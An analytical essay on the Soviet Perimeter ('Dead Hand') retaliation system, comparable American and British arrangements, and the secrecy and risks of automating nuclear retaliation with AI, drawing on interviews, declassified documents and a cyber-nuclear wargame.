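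Perimeter was also one of several backups. A 2018 report by the Russian agency Interfax, translated on the same blog, describes it as part of a larger system called Link. Link included Il-86 command aircraft for the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, which could trail an eight-kilometre antenna to transmit launch commands. Other aircraft would relay the orders to distant regions and to submarines. A second type of command missile, Gorn, travelled on mobile launchers. An American planner who had located the Perimeter bunkers would still have had to find these aircraft and mobile launchers.

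### How automatic it was

Hoffman says that Soviet planners drew up a version without the men in the bunker but decided it was too risky to leave the decision to computers. He calls that rejected design "Dead Hand" and uses "Perimeter" for the system they built, in which the officers acted as a "human firewall".

Former Soviet officials who should have known disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic launch trigger. From 1989, John Hines and his colleagues at BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed former officials for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) pointed out the disagreement in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, when the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, released the resulting study. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had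 explored automatic triggers, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed, though leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger themselves, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would fire the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. According to his account in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". In a note, Hines identifies Korobushin as the officer who had told him months earlier that an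 automatic launch system existed.

Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent naming. People have used "Dead Hand" for the whole system, for the unmanned trigger and, in Timoshenko's case, for one component of Perimeter. A witness who says Dead Hand never entered service could therefore agree on every fact with one who says Perimeter did. But naming can't explain all of the disagreement, because some interviewees specifically said the automatic trigger was in place.

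The evidence still favors the view that Perimeter kept a human at the last step. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and his account fits those of Danilevich and Yarynich, who came to the subject through different jobs. Outside specialists have also moved toward this view. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert then at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times in 1993 about an automated system that could respond after the top commanders had died, but by 2007 he was calling it semi-automatic. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also concludes that Perimeter needs a human to act before it can launch.

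But it was probably a close decision. Hines inferred that Akhromeev rejected the trigger after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Perimeter entered service the following year, so the fully automatic version may have remained under consideration until a few months before then. All of this depends on an interview that Hines wrote up from notes, because many of his subjects disliked tape recorders.

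The accounts also leave the officers' role unclear. Hoffman says three or four were on duty, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in a commentary on Thompson's article that still called the system "alleged", mentions a single man with a launch button. Hoffman says the officers "were empowered to launch" once the conditions were met, which suggests that they could have declined. But they would have been cut off from every superior, and their checklist would have indicated that their country had just suffered a nuclear attack. The published testimony does not settle whether their commanders expected them to deliberate or simply to complete the procedure.

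### Whether it still works

Timoshenko wrote that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, at American insistence, under the START I arms reduction treaty. The blog's author put a question mark after that claim. In 2018, General Viktor Yesin told the Russian weekly Zvezda that the system "is functioning, and it is even improved". Yesin led the main staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, so he was in a position to know about any shutdown in 1995. His remark does not rule one out, since Russia could have restored the system later.

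Yesin did not explain what had improved. Russian Defense Policy points out that he also did not say how the system is activated or whether it has the sensors and link monitors it would need to work alone. Outsiders can therefore learn little about how automatic "Perimeter" is now from confirmation that it exists. Even if the command missiles are in excellent order, an officer may still have to launch them.

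In November 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". The Moscow Times (2020) reported the remark alongside a description of Perimeter. Former president Dmitry Medvedev publicly alluded to the Dead Hand in 2025. On the available evidence, some form of the system probably still exists, but no public source establishes whether it now includes machine learning.

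### Why build it, and why hide it

Hoffman explains Perimeter as a response to the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet political leadership a target, and Pentagon officials told Hoffman that the government leaked this part deliberately. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission's agendas for the third quarter of 1983, Hoffman found about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on the planned missile shield that President Reagan had announced a few months earlier.

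The Pershings made the project urgent, but these fears cannot explain how it started, because the decree on the command missile came six years before PD-59. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, Hines (1995) writes that Soviet commanders in the 1960s planned to strike first if they saw an attack coming, because their missiles took hours to prepare and they doubted that their command system would survive. In the early 1970s the political leadership, increasingly aware of what a nuclear war would do, pressed them to prepare for retaliation as well. The Soviets hardened missile silos, cut launch times and developed backup command systems, which Hines says included the Dead Hand.

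None of this required secrecy. Yarynich thought that the Soviet Union should have told the Americans about the system, and Hoffman agrees that hiding it was a dangerous mistake. PD-59 is an example of the harm the secrecy may have done. The United States was advertising a threat to kill the Soviet leaders, and that threat would have looked much less useful to American planners if they had known that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation.

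In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gave several reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They were secretive by habit, and they worried that the Americans would disable a system they knew about. The reason he found most interesting was that "they also built the system to deter themselves".

Habit is a plausible explanation for the secrecy. Danilevich told Hines that the results of a 1972 study of an American nuclear attack never circulated, and that later models used coefficients that made the predicted destruction look more acceptable. A state that hid such findings from its own officers probably needed no special reason to hide a command system from its arms negotiators, let alone from the Americans.

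Hoffman also suspects that the Soviets feared the Americans would target the system if they found out about it, though he says he has no proof. That fear would be a better reason to hide the bunkers and radio frequencies than to hide the system's existence, although announcing the system would have prompted American intelligence to start looking for them.

The claim that Perimeter deterred Soviet leaders themselves rests on the choice they would face after a warning of incoming missiles. A leader would have a few minutes to decide whether to launch on information that might be false or wait for an attack that might kill him and everyone else who could order a reply. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no retaliation, and if it was true, the officers in the bunker would retaliate for him. The space historian Aleksandr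 Zheleznyakov, one of Thompson's sources, said Perimeter was meant to calm the hotheads by assuring them of revenge.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a leader thinks starting a nuclear war by mistake would be exactly as bad as suffering an attack and failing to retaliate at all. Let *w* be the probability that the warning is real, and *r* the share of full retaliation that he expects to follow if he waits and the attack comes. Waiting is the better choice as long as

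1 − *w* > *w* × (1 − *r*), that is, as long as *w* < 1/(2 − *r*).

Without a backup, *r* might be 10 percent, and he would launch if he was more than 53 percent sure of the warning. If Perimeter raised *r* to 90 percent, he would launch only if he was more than 91 percent sure.

This assumes that the missiles survive to receive the order. Asked in 2018 whether Perimeter could guarantee retaliation, Yesin answered that by the time it operated "we can launch only the missiles which survive". If half survived, *r* would rise only from 5 to 45 percent, and the threshold from 51 to 65 percent. Soviet specialists were pessimistic about this. Surikov told Hines that truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. He said he meant the launchers and missiles as well as the communications, which were the only part Perimeter could back up.

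The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but there is little evidence that Soviet leaders followed it. That evidence comes from a few interviews conducted about 25 years after the system entered service. Yarynich had helped to build Perimeter and may have preferred to remember it as a safety device. The BDM researchers themselves warned that memories become distorted over time and that people recall selectively. A Soviet document from the 1970s or 1980s that gave restraint as a purpose would make the account far stronger, but none appears in the sources that Hoffman, Thompson and Hines used.

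Hines's interviews support part of the claim, showing political leaders who dreaded nuclear war and wanted an alternative to striking first. According to a general who was present at a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to push a button and wanted assurance that it was only an exercise. But the interviews also suggest a less flattering motive. The military seriously doubted that the politicians would react quickly and decisively to a real attack, and Brezhnev's behaviour can't have reassured them. A general who expected the leader to hesitate would have wanted Perimeter as insurance against indecision, whereas Zheleznyakov describes it as insurance against rashness. Either motive would have led to the same equipment. Hines also found that the military apparently never gave up the option of striking first, so waiting was not the policy, even though Perimeter made it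 easier.

Even if Perimeter's main purpose was restraint, that alone does not explain the secrecy. The Soviets could hide the system without defeating this purpose, since their own leaders were the people who had to know about it. But telling the Americans would have added deterrence without making Soviet leaders any less patient, so habit and the fear of countermeasures are still the better explanations for why the Soviets hid it.

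### What the Americans and the British hid

The United States solved the same problem through predelegation, in which a president authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved such instructions for air defence in late 1956 and for top commanders in the Atlantic, in Europe and at Strategic Air Command in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The instructions applied if an attack left no time to consult the president or made it impossible to reach him.

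Commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons came with conditions. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a February 1957 document posted on The President and the Bomb, limited them to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Eisenhower insisted that commanders know a nuclear attack on the continental United States had actually occurred before retaliating for it. But the final instructions, which Burr (2001) published, also covered a major assault on American forces abroad and did not distinguish clearly between nuclear and conventional attacks. The American commander in Europe could therefore have started a nuclear war on his own authority if Soviet-bloc tanks had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany.

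Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He wanted to keep them from allies as well as from the Soviet Union. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, warned at a meeting in June 1958 that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of the weapons or expel American forces. Scholars first wrote about the arrangement in the early 1980s, and the government did not release the instructions until 2001.

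Secrecy from allies and the public also made it easier to keep a risky policy in place. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions although his aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he couldn't reach the president. The instructions were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least into the late 1980s. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of it still existed.

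McNamara's worry applies to Perimeter too. An accidental explosion at a Soviet missile base and a communications failure could in principle have met two of the system's three conditions. The remaining protection was that the system would normally have been switched off.

The United States hid much less about its airborne command post. From February 1961 until July 1990, the US Air Force kept at least one aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times, with a general on board who could take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters of Strategic Air Command. The government made no secret of the flights, because an enemy had to know that destroying the headquarters would not stop the United States from commanding its nuclear forces, but it concealed the aircraft's position and the codes it carried. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, much like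 the Soviet command missiles. Perimeter was unusual because of the steps that led up to the rocket launch, especially the transfer of authority to a few officers after a set of sensor readings.

Britain's letters of last resort are publicly known, but their contents are secret. Every new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

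As with the hired agent in Koçkesen and Ok's model, outsiders can see the arrangement but not the instructions. But they cannot infer from the arrangement that the instructions are tough, because every prime minister has to write a letter, whatever it says. A rival has to guess the instructions from what it knows about the prime minister. Even a modest chance that the letter orders retaliation and that the crew would obey may be enough to deter the rival.

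| Arrangement | What was public at the time | What was secret | Who takes the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Nothing reliable until the early 1990s | Its existence, its conditions and whether it was on | Officers in a bunker, on most accounts |
| US predelegation | Nothing documented until the 1980s | Who held the authority and in what conditions | A senior commander |
| US airborne command post | Its existence and its constant flights | Its position and codes | A general on board, subject to his orders |
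| Letters of last resort | Their existence and purpose | The instructions | A submarine's commander and crew |

The airborne post and the letters come closest to what a deterrent needs. A rival who knows about them knows that killing the national leadership may not prevent retaliation, but lacks information that would help him stop it or predict it exactly. The governments that adopted predelegation and Perimeter kept them secret, so their rivals got no such warning. Neither government seems to have suffered for it, but as far as anybody knows, neither arrangement ever had to deter someone who was about to attack because he believed it did not exist.

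### What an AI system would change

Perimeter, which analysts often cite as a precedent for putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, is a good precedent for keeping such a system secret but a poor one for its technology.

Perimeter's logic was simple enough to check completely. Hoffman's checklist has three yes-or-no conditions, and only one of their eight possible combinations permits a launch. The difficult part was the sensors. Timoshenko asks how a machine can know when the time has come, neither too early nor too late, and says that many conditions could block the system's operation. A learned model that combines satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports has the same trouble with its sensors, and its designers also cannot check its output for every combination of inputs.

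Perimeter also relied on unusually solid evidence, because it waited for nuclear weapons to explode. Warning systems have to detect missiles that are still on their way, and they can raise false alarms, as the Soviet system did in 1983. Publicly known military AI projects, such as the Pentagon's threat-assessment tool, mostly concern this earlier stage. The whole argument for restraint depends on Perimeter waiting for explosions, since that allowed a Soviet leader to wait too. If a state connected a threat-assessment tool to a retaliation system, it would give up that feature.

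Perimeter was meant to lie dormant in peacetime, so an error in its sensors would usually have had no consequences. Software for warning and planning runs every day, so it has more opportunities to make mistakes, but its operators also have a record of how it behaves under ordinary conditions. Soviet officers are unlikely to have had such a record for Perimeter, because it was normally off.

The men in the Perimeter bunker could verify much for themselves. They could try the telephone, and they would probably have felt any nearby explosions. An officer who receives a 94 percent confidence score from a learned model can't check it the same way in the time available. So "a human takes the last step" may be accurate for both arrangements, even though the humans do quite different jobs.

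The secrecy carries over to AI much more directly. More than thirty years after the first public reports, and after interviews with several of the people responsible, specialists still disagree about whether Perimeter ever had an automatic trigger. Yet its bunkers, rockets and seismic sensors leave far more traces than a software setting does. Like the Soviet negotiators, today's diplomats cannot offer to limit a system that their own government has not told them about. If they deny in good faith that it exists, the other side may later take the denial for a lie.

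## Why states automate retaliation and why they hide it

Soviet planners built Perimeter because they feared an attack that would kill their leaders within minutes. The same fear now appears in American arguments for automation. A newer fear is that AI will help a rival find the submarines and mobile missiles a country needs for a second strike. A government that automates retaliation with AI also has a better reason to keep its system secret than the owner of Kahn's doomsday machine would have had, because a rival who understood the system might be able to fool it.

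### The case for an American dead hand

In a 2019 article on the website of Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that American leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. For hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at around five times the speed of sound, they quoted a RAND engineer's estimate of perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. Other new weapons are slower but harder to detect, such as stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. Lowther and McGiffin feared that an attacker would use these first, to disable the American command system.

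They considered three remedies that did not involve AI. The United States could make its forces better able to survive an attack, for example by moving missiles from silos to roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, which they called antithetical to American values. Or it could put its own fast missiles close to its rivals and hope that the shared danger would lead to arms control, which wouldn't work if China refused to take part.

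Their remaining option was an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks, and the software would detect an attack, choose the matching preapproved response and direct the forces. This would leave much more to the software than Perimeter did with its three yes-or-no conditions.

Lowther and McGiffin restated the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, 2024), citing China's nuclear build-up, Russian threats and North Korea's growing arsenal. In this version, a newly elected president would work through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic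 mode and tell the adversary about the switch. Several differently designed algorithms would perform each task, and a human would have to step in whenever they disagreed.

According to the article, presidents do not take part in the military's regular command exercises and would have less than ten minutes to make a choice they had never practised. The peacetime rehearsals in this proposal would help with that even if there were no automatic mode and a human gave every order.

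Requiring the algorithms to agree is less of a safeguard than it seems. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one harmless event in a thousand for an attack. If their errors are unrelated, all three will make the same mistake only once in a billion events. But engineers would have to rely on simulated attacks to train or test all three, and a flaw in the simulations could cause the algorithms to make the same errors, pushing the rate back towards one in a thousand. Requiring agreement also makes the system more likely to miss an attack. If each algorithm recognises 95 percent of real attacks, and their misses are unrelated, all three will recognise only about 86 percent. When the algorithms disagreed, a human would have to decide in the few minutes the system was supposed to save.

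*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, calls the opposing position "nuclear automation pessimism". Pessimists argue that automated systems will sometimes fail, as early-warning systems did during the Cold War, and that training data is scarce. An article in War on the Rocks cites failures elsewhere, including the flight-control software behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It also warns that hackers could use an automated launch system to start a war between their enemies, or could weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

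The proposal also treats the loss of leaders and the loss of weapons as one problem, but they need different solutions. If an attack kills the leaders, a backup system can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded, as Perimeter was designed to do, and then send orders to submarines that the attacker has not found. Speed matters only for weapons that the incoming missiles would destroy on the ground. To save those, the system would have to launch them on warning alone, so a false alarm could start a war.

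In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI has failed many times and that a system could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program can learn Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever option the country chose. Their case for speed would be much stronger if submarines could no longer hide.

### Insecure states and risky automation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued that the risk a state will accept from automation depends on how secure it thinks its second strike is. A state confident that it can retaliate gains a little speed and precision from automation, and has to weigh this against the chance of an accident. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its command system has much more to gain, so it might automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or adopt a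 more automated launch posture.

Automating retaliation could benefit an insecure state far more than a secure one. As a rough illustration, suppose automation raises the chance that a secure state's retaliation works from 90 to 95 percent, and an insecure state's from 10 to 90 percent. If both value the ability to retaliate equally, the insecure state gains 16 times as much and could rationally accept 16 times the risk of an accidental launch, even though other countries would bear much of that risk.

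The paper also gives a domestic motive for automation. A regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Such a regime would want to hide the details from its own generals as well as from its rivals.

Seven years later, Horowitz (2026) made the same argument more tentatively, writing that states more confident in their second strike appear less likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. He stressed that it is still early in the age of AI. The claim is hard to test because so few states have nuclear weapons. Perimeter fits it, since Soviet commanders doubted that their command system would survive. But the Eisenhower administration also worried about losing contact with its commanders, and it gave authority to generals rather than machines. Insecurity may therefore lead a state to loosen control over its weapons without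 determining whether it delegates to software or people.

If the argument is right, the more successful a country appears to be at finding its rival's submarines, the more reason the rival has to automate retaliation.

### Whether AI can find hidden forces

Shanahan thinks that pairing AI surveillance of nuclear forces with automated launch would further increase the temptation to strike first. But his warning is conditional, and he does not report that any state can reliably track another's submarines or mobile missiles.

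The hunt for hidden forces is much older than AI. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, traces its history and covers Cold War espionage, signals intelligence and overflights, according to a review by H-Diplo/ISSF. Horowitz and colleagues explain what AI might add. Mobile launchers and submarines are protected mainly by the difficulty of finding them and tracking them long enough for a weapon to arrive. Machine learning could sort through far more sensor data than human analysts can, and uncrewed vessels could follow submarines. But the attacker would need accurate, real-time information on the whole force, which is much harder than occasionally finding a launcher.

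Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, two or three would survive. If the attacker's failures are unrelated, its chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 percent. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) points out that a single missed missile can kill millions of people. False alarms add to the difficulty. If the launchers are hidden among 50,000 similar trucks and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the trucks, it will flag about 500 trucks along with about 48 real launchers.

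This arithmetic is less comforting if one technique works against every launcher. A new sensor that can see through a particular kind of camouflage might reveal all 50 at once, so the chance of destroying them all could be closer to 95 percent than to 8. The attacker would still have to be confident that the technique would work during an attack.

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, argues that defenders can prevent this kind of certainty. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's 2023 book of the same name, explains that he thinks total awareness is out of reach because reasoning under uncertainty is so difficult. He proposes "fog-of-war machines", systems of deception that combine AI-generated deepfakes, false signals and tricks against radar. In War on the Rocks' *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Geist discusses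 the problems of adapting AI to deal with military deception, and what a world dominated by deception might look like.

Deception should work well against learned models, since crafted inputs can cause them to make errors with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known complete solution. A state hiding its launchers has a further advantage, because an attacker's software has to learn to recognise them from images, and the state controls what satellites see. It could keep the launchers in one type of shelter for years and use another in a crisis. More images of the first type would then make the attacker more confident but no more likely to find the launchers in a crisis.

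Geist's argument is a strong answer to the claim that better AI must make it impossible to hide nuclear weapons, since the defender needs only a few weapons to survive and the attacker needs to find nearly all of them. But it doesn't remove the pressure to automate, because a government cannot easily tell whether its deception is working. A rival who had seen through it would keep quiet, as the US Navy did while it was tracking Soviet submarines. Horowitz and colleagues expected AI to be seen as improving attacks on nuclear forces, whether or not it did. A government could therefore automate retaliation because it feared for its submarines, even if they were safe.

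Deception can also fool warning systems. The false signals that protect a launcher could hide an attack or imitate one. If Geist is right, hidden forces will be safer than many people fear, but a system that launches based on sensor data will be more dangerous.

### When concealment is worth the cost

The possibility of deception gives governments a reason to hide how an automated system works. Revealing a clandestine capability can deter a rival but also helps it respond, so Green and Long suggest that policymakers ask whether the capability is unique and whether the rival could counter it.

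Their clearest case for concealment is CANOPY WING, an alleged American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, it was meant to interfere with the Soviet command system, including the control of nuclear forces. The United States had nothing to replace it with, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so revealing the programme to them would have meant losing it.

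The opposite case came in 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet radio traffic to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how its air defences had shot down a Korean airliner. The political gain was worth the small military loss from revealing that the United States could intercept this traffic. That ability was useful but hardly unique. The Soviets could have responded by changing their procedures and encryption, but that would have been expensive, and their air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

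In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a longer academic version, Green and Long (2020) conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. The article drew some published criticism in *Correspondence*, where Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the risk that clandestine technology will spread. The two tests can miss this risk, since a disclosure that does not help a rival counter a capability may still help that rival, or someone else, copy it.

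Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes two objections that matter more for automated retaliation. He argues that Green and Long confuse a capability, the ability to do something, with the equipment that does it. A government can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the missile's technical data secret, so it does not simply have to choose between concealing and revealing. He also points out that secrecy has military drawbacks. Crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly, and the weapon may not work at all.

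An AI retaliation system gives different answers to Green and Long's tests depending on which part of it a government is thinking of revealing.

| What a rival might learn | Could the owner replace it? | Could the rival counter it? | What the tests favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | It would not need to | Hardly, without further details | Revealing |
| Which sensors it relies on | Slowly, if they are satellites | By jamming them or sending false signals | Concealing |
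| The learned model itself | By retraining it, perhaps with the same weakness | By testing a copy for inputs that fool it | Concealing |
| Flaws in its software | Quickly, but only if the owner knows about them | By attacking them before the owner finds them | Concealing |

Stealing the model would be especially useful to a rival. An attacker could use a copy of a simple tripwire to work out which sensors to destroy, but with a copy of a learned model it could run millions of simulated attacks, without the owner knowing, and look for one that the model classifies as harmless.

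Ordinary software flaws are also likely. Horowitz and colleagues recall that in 2007 a software fault disabled the navigation and some of the communications of eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line. They consider error-free software unrealistic except in very narrow applications. A government is therefore right to assume that its retaliation system has undiscovered flaws that a rival might find.

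But this makes Holmes's second objection more serious. A secret programme has few outside testers, rival contractors or experienced users to find its flaws. Hiding the details stops an enemy from finding weaknesses, but it also makes those weaknesses more likely to remain. Green and Long describe how secrecy limits even war planners. In some classified wargames, participants learn nothing about secret capabilities and have to trust that they will work. One American wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". A president who switched on a secret retaliation system might know little more about it than those participants did.

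### Secret attacks on a rival's command system

A government can also hide its ability to stop a rival from retaliating. Gartzke and Lindsay examined what would happen if a state secretly used cyber operations against an opponent's nuclear command system. These operations might blind sensors, insert false commands, block genuine ones or interfere with missile launches.

States have usually been able to display their nuclear weapons, because a rival who knows about them still cannot stop them. This openness helps both sides judge the balance of power. A cyberattack on nuclear command, however, must stay secret, because the target would repair the weakness if it learned of it. The attacker therefore cannot use its advantage as a threat. Gartzke and Lindsay call this a commitment problem, which makes cyber operations against nuclear command better for winning a war than for warning an opponent.

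The earlier example illustrates the danger. An unanswered first strike was worth 10 to the attacker, and one that met retaliation was worth −100. Suppose the defender believes it is 95 percent likely to retaliate. It expects the attacker to value a strike at about −95 and back down, so it stands firm in the crisis. But the attacker has secretly disabled most of the defender's command system and puts the chance of retaliation at 5 percent. It values a strike at +4.5 and attacks. Both sides acted sensibly given their beliefs, and the attacker could not have corrected the defender's mistake without losing its advantage.

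A secret backup system like Perimeter makes this situation worse, because the attacker is then mistaken too. It strikes believing it has disabled the defender's retaliation, and suffers that retaliation anyway. Each government had a sensible military reason to keep its secret, but the result can be a war that either might have prevented by revealing its secret in time.

Many analysts had worried that a state which noticed an attack on its command system would use its weapons before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this is possible, but argue that such a state might also realise that its position was weaker than it had thought, and compromise. They consider an undetected attack more dangerous.

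The evidence that such attacks are feasible is suggestive. The East German documents on CANOPY WING describe carbon-fibre particles to short-circuit communications equipment and computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay call these details "purported" and say that information about the programme remains sketchy. They also note that US warning systems have produced false reports of launches because of faulty components and, once, a training tape loaded into the live system. They reason that what happens by accident must be technically possible to do on purpose. But the accidents did not require anyone to break in undetected or control the result, and American officers discovered the mistakes and recovered. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* says that the difficulty of gaining covert remote control of nuclear command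 systems "cannot be overstated".

### What players did in a cyber-nuclear wargame

There are no real cases of leaders responding to a cyberattack on nuclear command, so researchers have used wargames. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one with 580 players in 115 teams, held at institutions including the Naval War College, Harvard and Stanford, and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent of the players were American. Most described themselves as senior professionals, and roughly one in six had technical or policy expertise on nuclear weapons.

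Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber "exploit" that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same ability against them. Other teams received both the exploit and this warning, or neither. The teams then wrote response plans for two scenarios. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

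| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 82% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 92% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | Had none |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | Had none |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9 percent did in the second, and all of those teams had an exploit. Teams that knew about a weakness in their own command system did not rush to launch before they lost the ability. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more cautious, and one had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

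Confidence in an exploit seems to have been more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. The instructions described both in almost identical language, with the same uncertainties, yet players trusted their own exploit and tended to play down their own vulnerability. Slightly more than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. Forty-three teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces in that scenario, and 39 of them relied on a cyberattack, with about half combining it with conventional strikes or other military action.

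The players' response to vulnerability supports the argument that insecurity leads to automation. Many teams planned to give launch authority to lower commanders or to automate launch, so that the neighbour's hackers could not prevent retaliation. One team wrote that it would emphasise "dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have let lower-level commanders retaliate for a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. Under such a rule, a cyberattack, or a computer failure that looked like one, could start a nuclear war.

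Unlike the Soviet and American governments during the Cold War, these teams intended to tell their opponent about the arrangements. One planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Many teams that used an exploit liked it partly because it was covert. Without being told to, players publicised what would deter their opponent and hid what would help them win, much as Green and Long's argument would predict. But the players did not have to build a system that would last for decades or worry that a rival would study it.

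The researchers do not say how many teams chose automation, so "many" can't be turned into a rate. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21 percent that used nuclear weapons was around six teams. No opponent responded to the plans, and the researchers deliberately made the exploit much more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, later complained that too much research rests on unfounded assumptions about what cyberattacks can do and how nuclear decision-makers would react. The game provides some evidence about those reactions, though mostly from people who have never made nuclear decisions, and none about what cyberattacks can do.

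The game was about cyberattacks, not AI, but software that appeared to have located a rival's submarines could have the same effect as the exploit. It could lead a government to believe that an attack on the rival's nuclear forces would succeed. Such software would usually give a confidence score, but that might not prevent overconfidence, since the players became overconfident even when their instructions stressed the uncertainty.

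### Showing the effect and hiding the method

States that disclose a capability partially, showing what it can do but not how it works, are trying to gain the political benefits of revealing it without the military drawbacks. Green and Long's main example is the American deception about stealth aircraft. It probably benefited from the "Farewell Dossier", a French intelligence success that revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology. American officials who knew what the Soviets were looking for could mix false information with enough truth to make it believable.

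Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies several such cases, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft and the Homing Overlay Experiments, a series of missile-defence tests. A War on the Rocks article based on the same idea, also titled *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a government may want its rival to react. American spending on bombers, for example, exploited the Soviet military's preoccupation with air defence. An automated retaliation system is poorly suited to this kind of provocation, because the rival's obvious reaction is to automate too.

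A rival may also suspect that a partial disclosure is a bluff, and the evidence that would prove it true is often what the government most needs to hide. The American intercepts in 1983 were convincing because the government released the recordings, which it could do because they revealed few secrets. If the United States told North Korea that it could disable North Korean missiles with a cyberattack, North Korea would probably not believe the claim without a demonstration, which would show its engineers where to look for the weakness.

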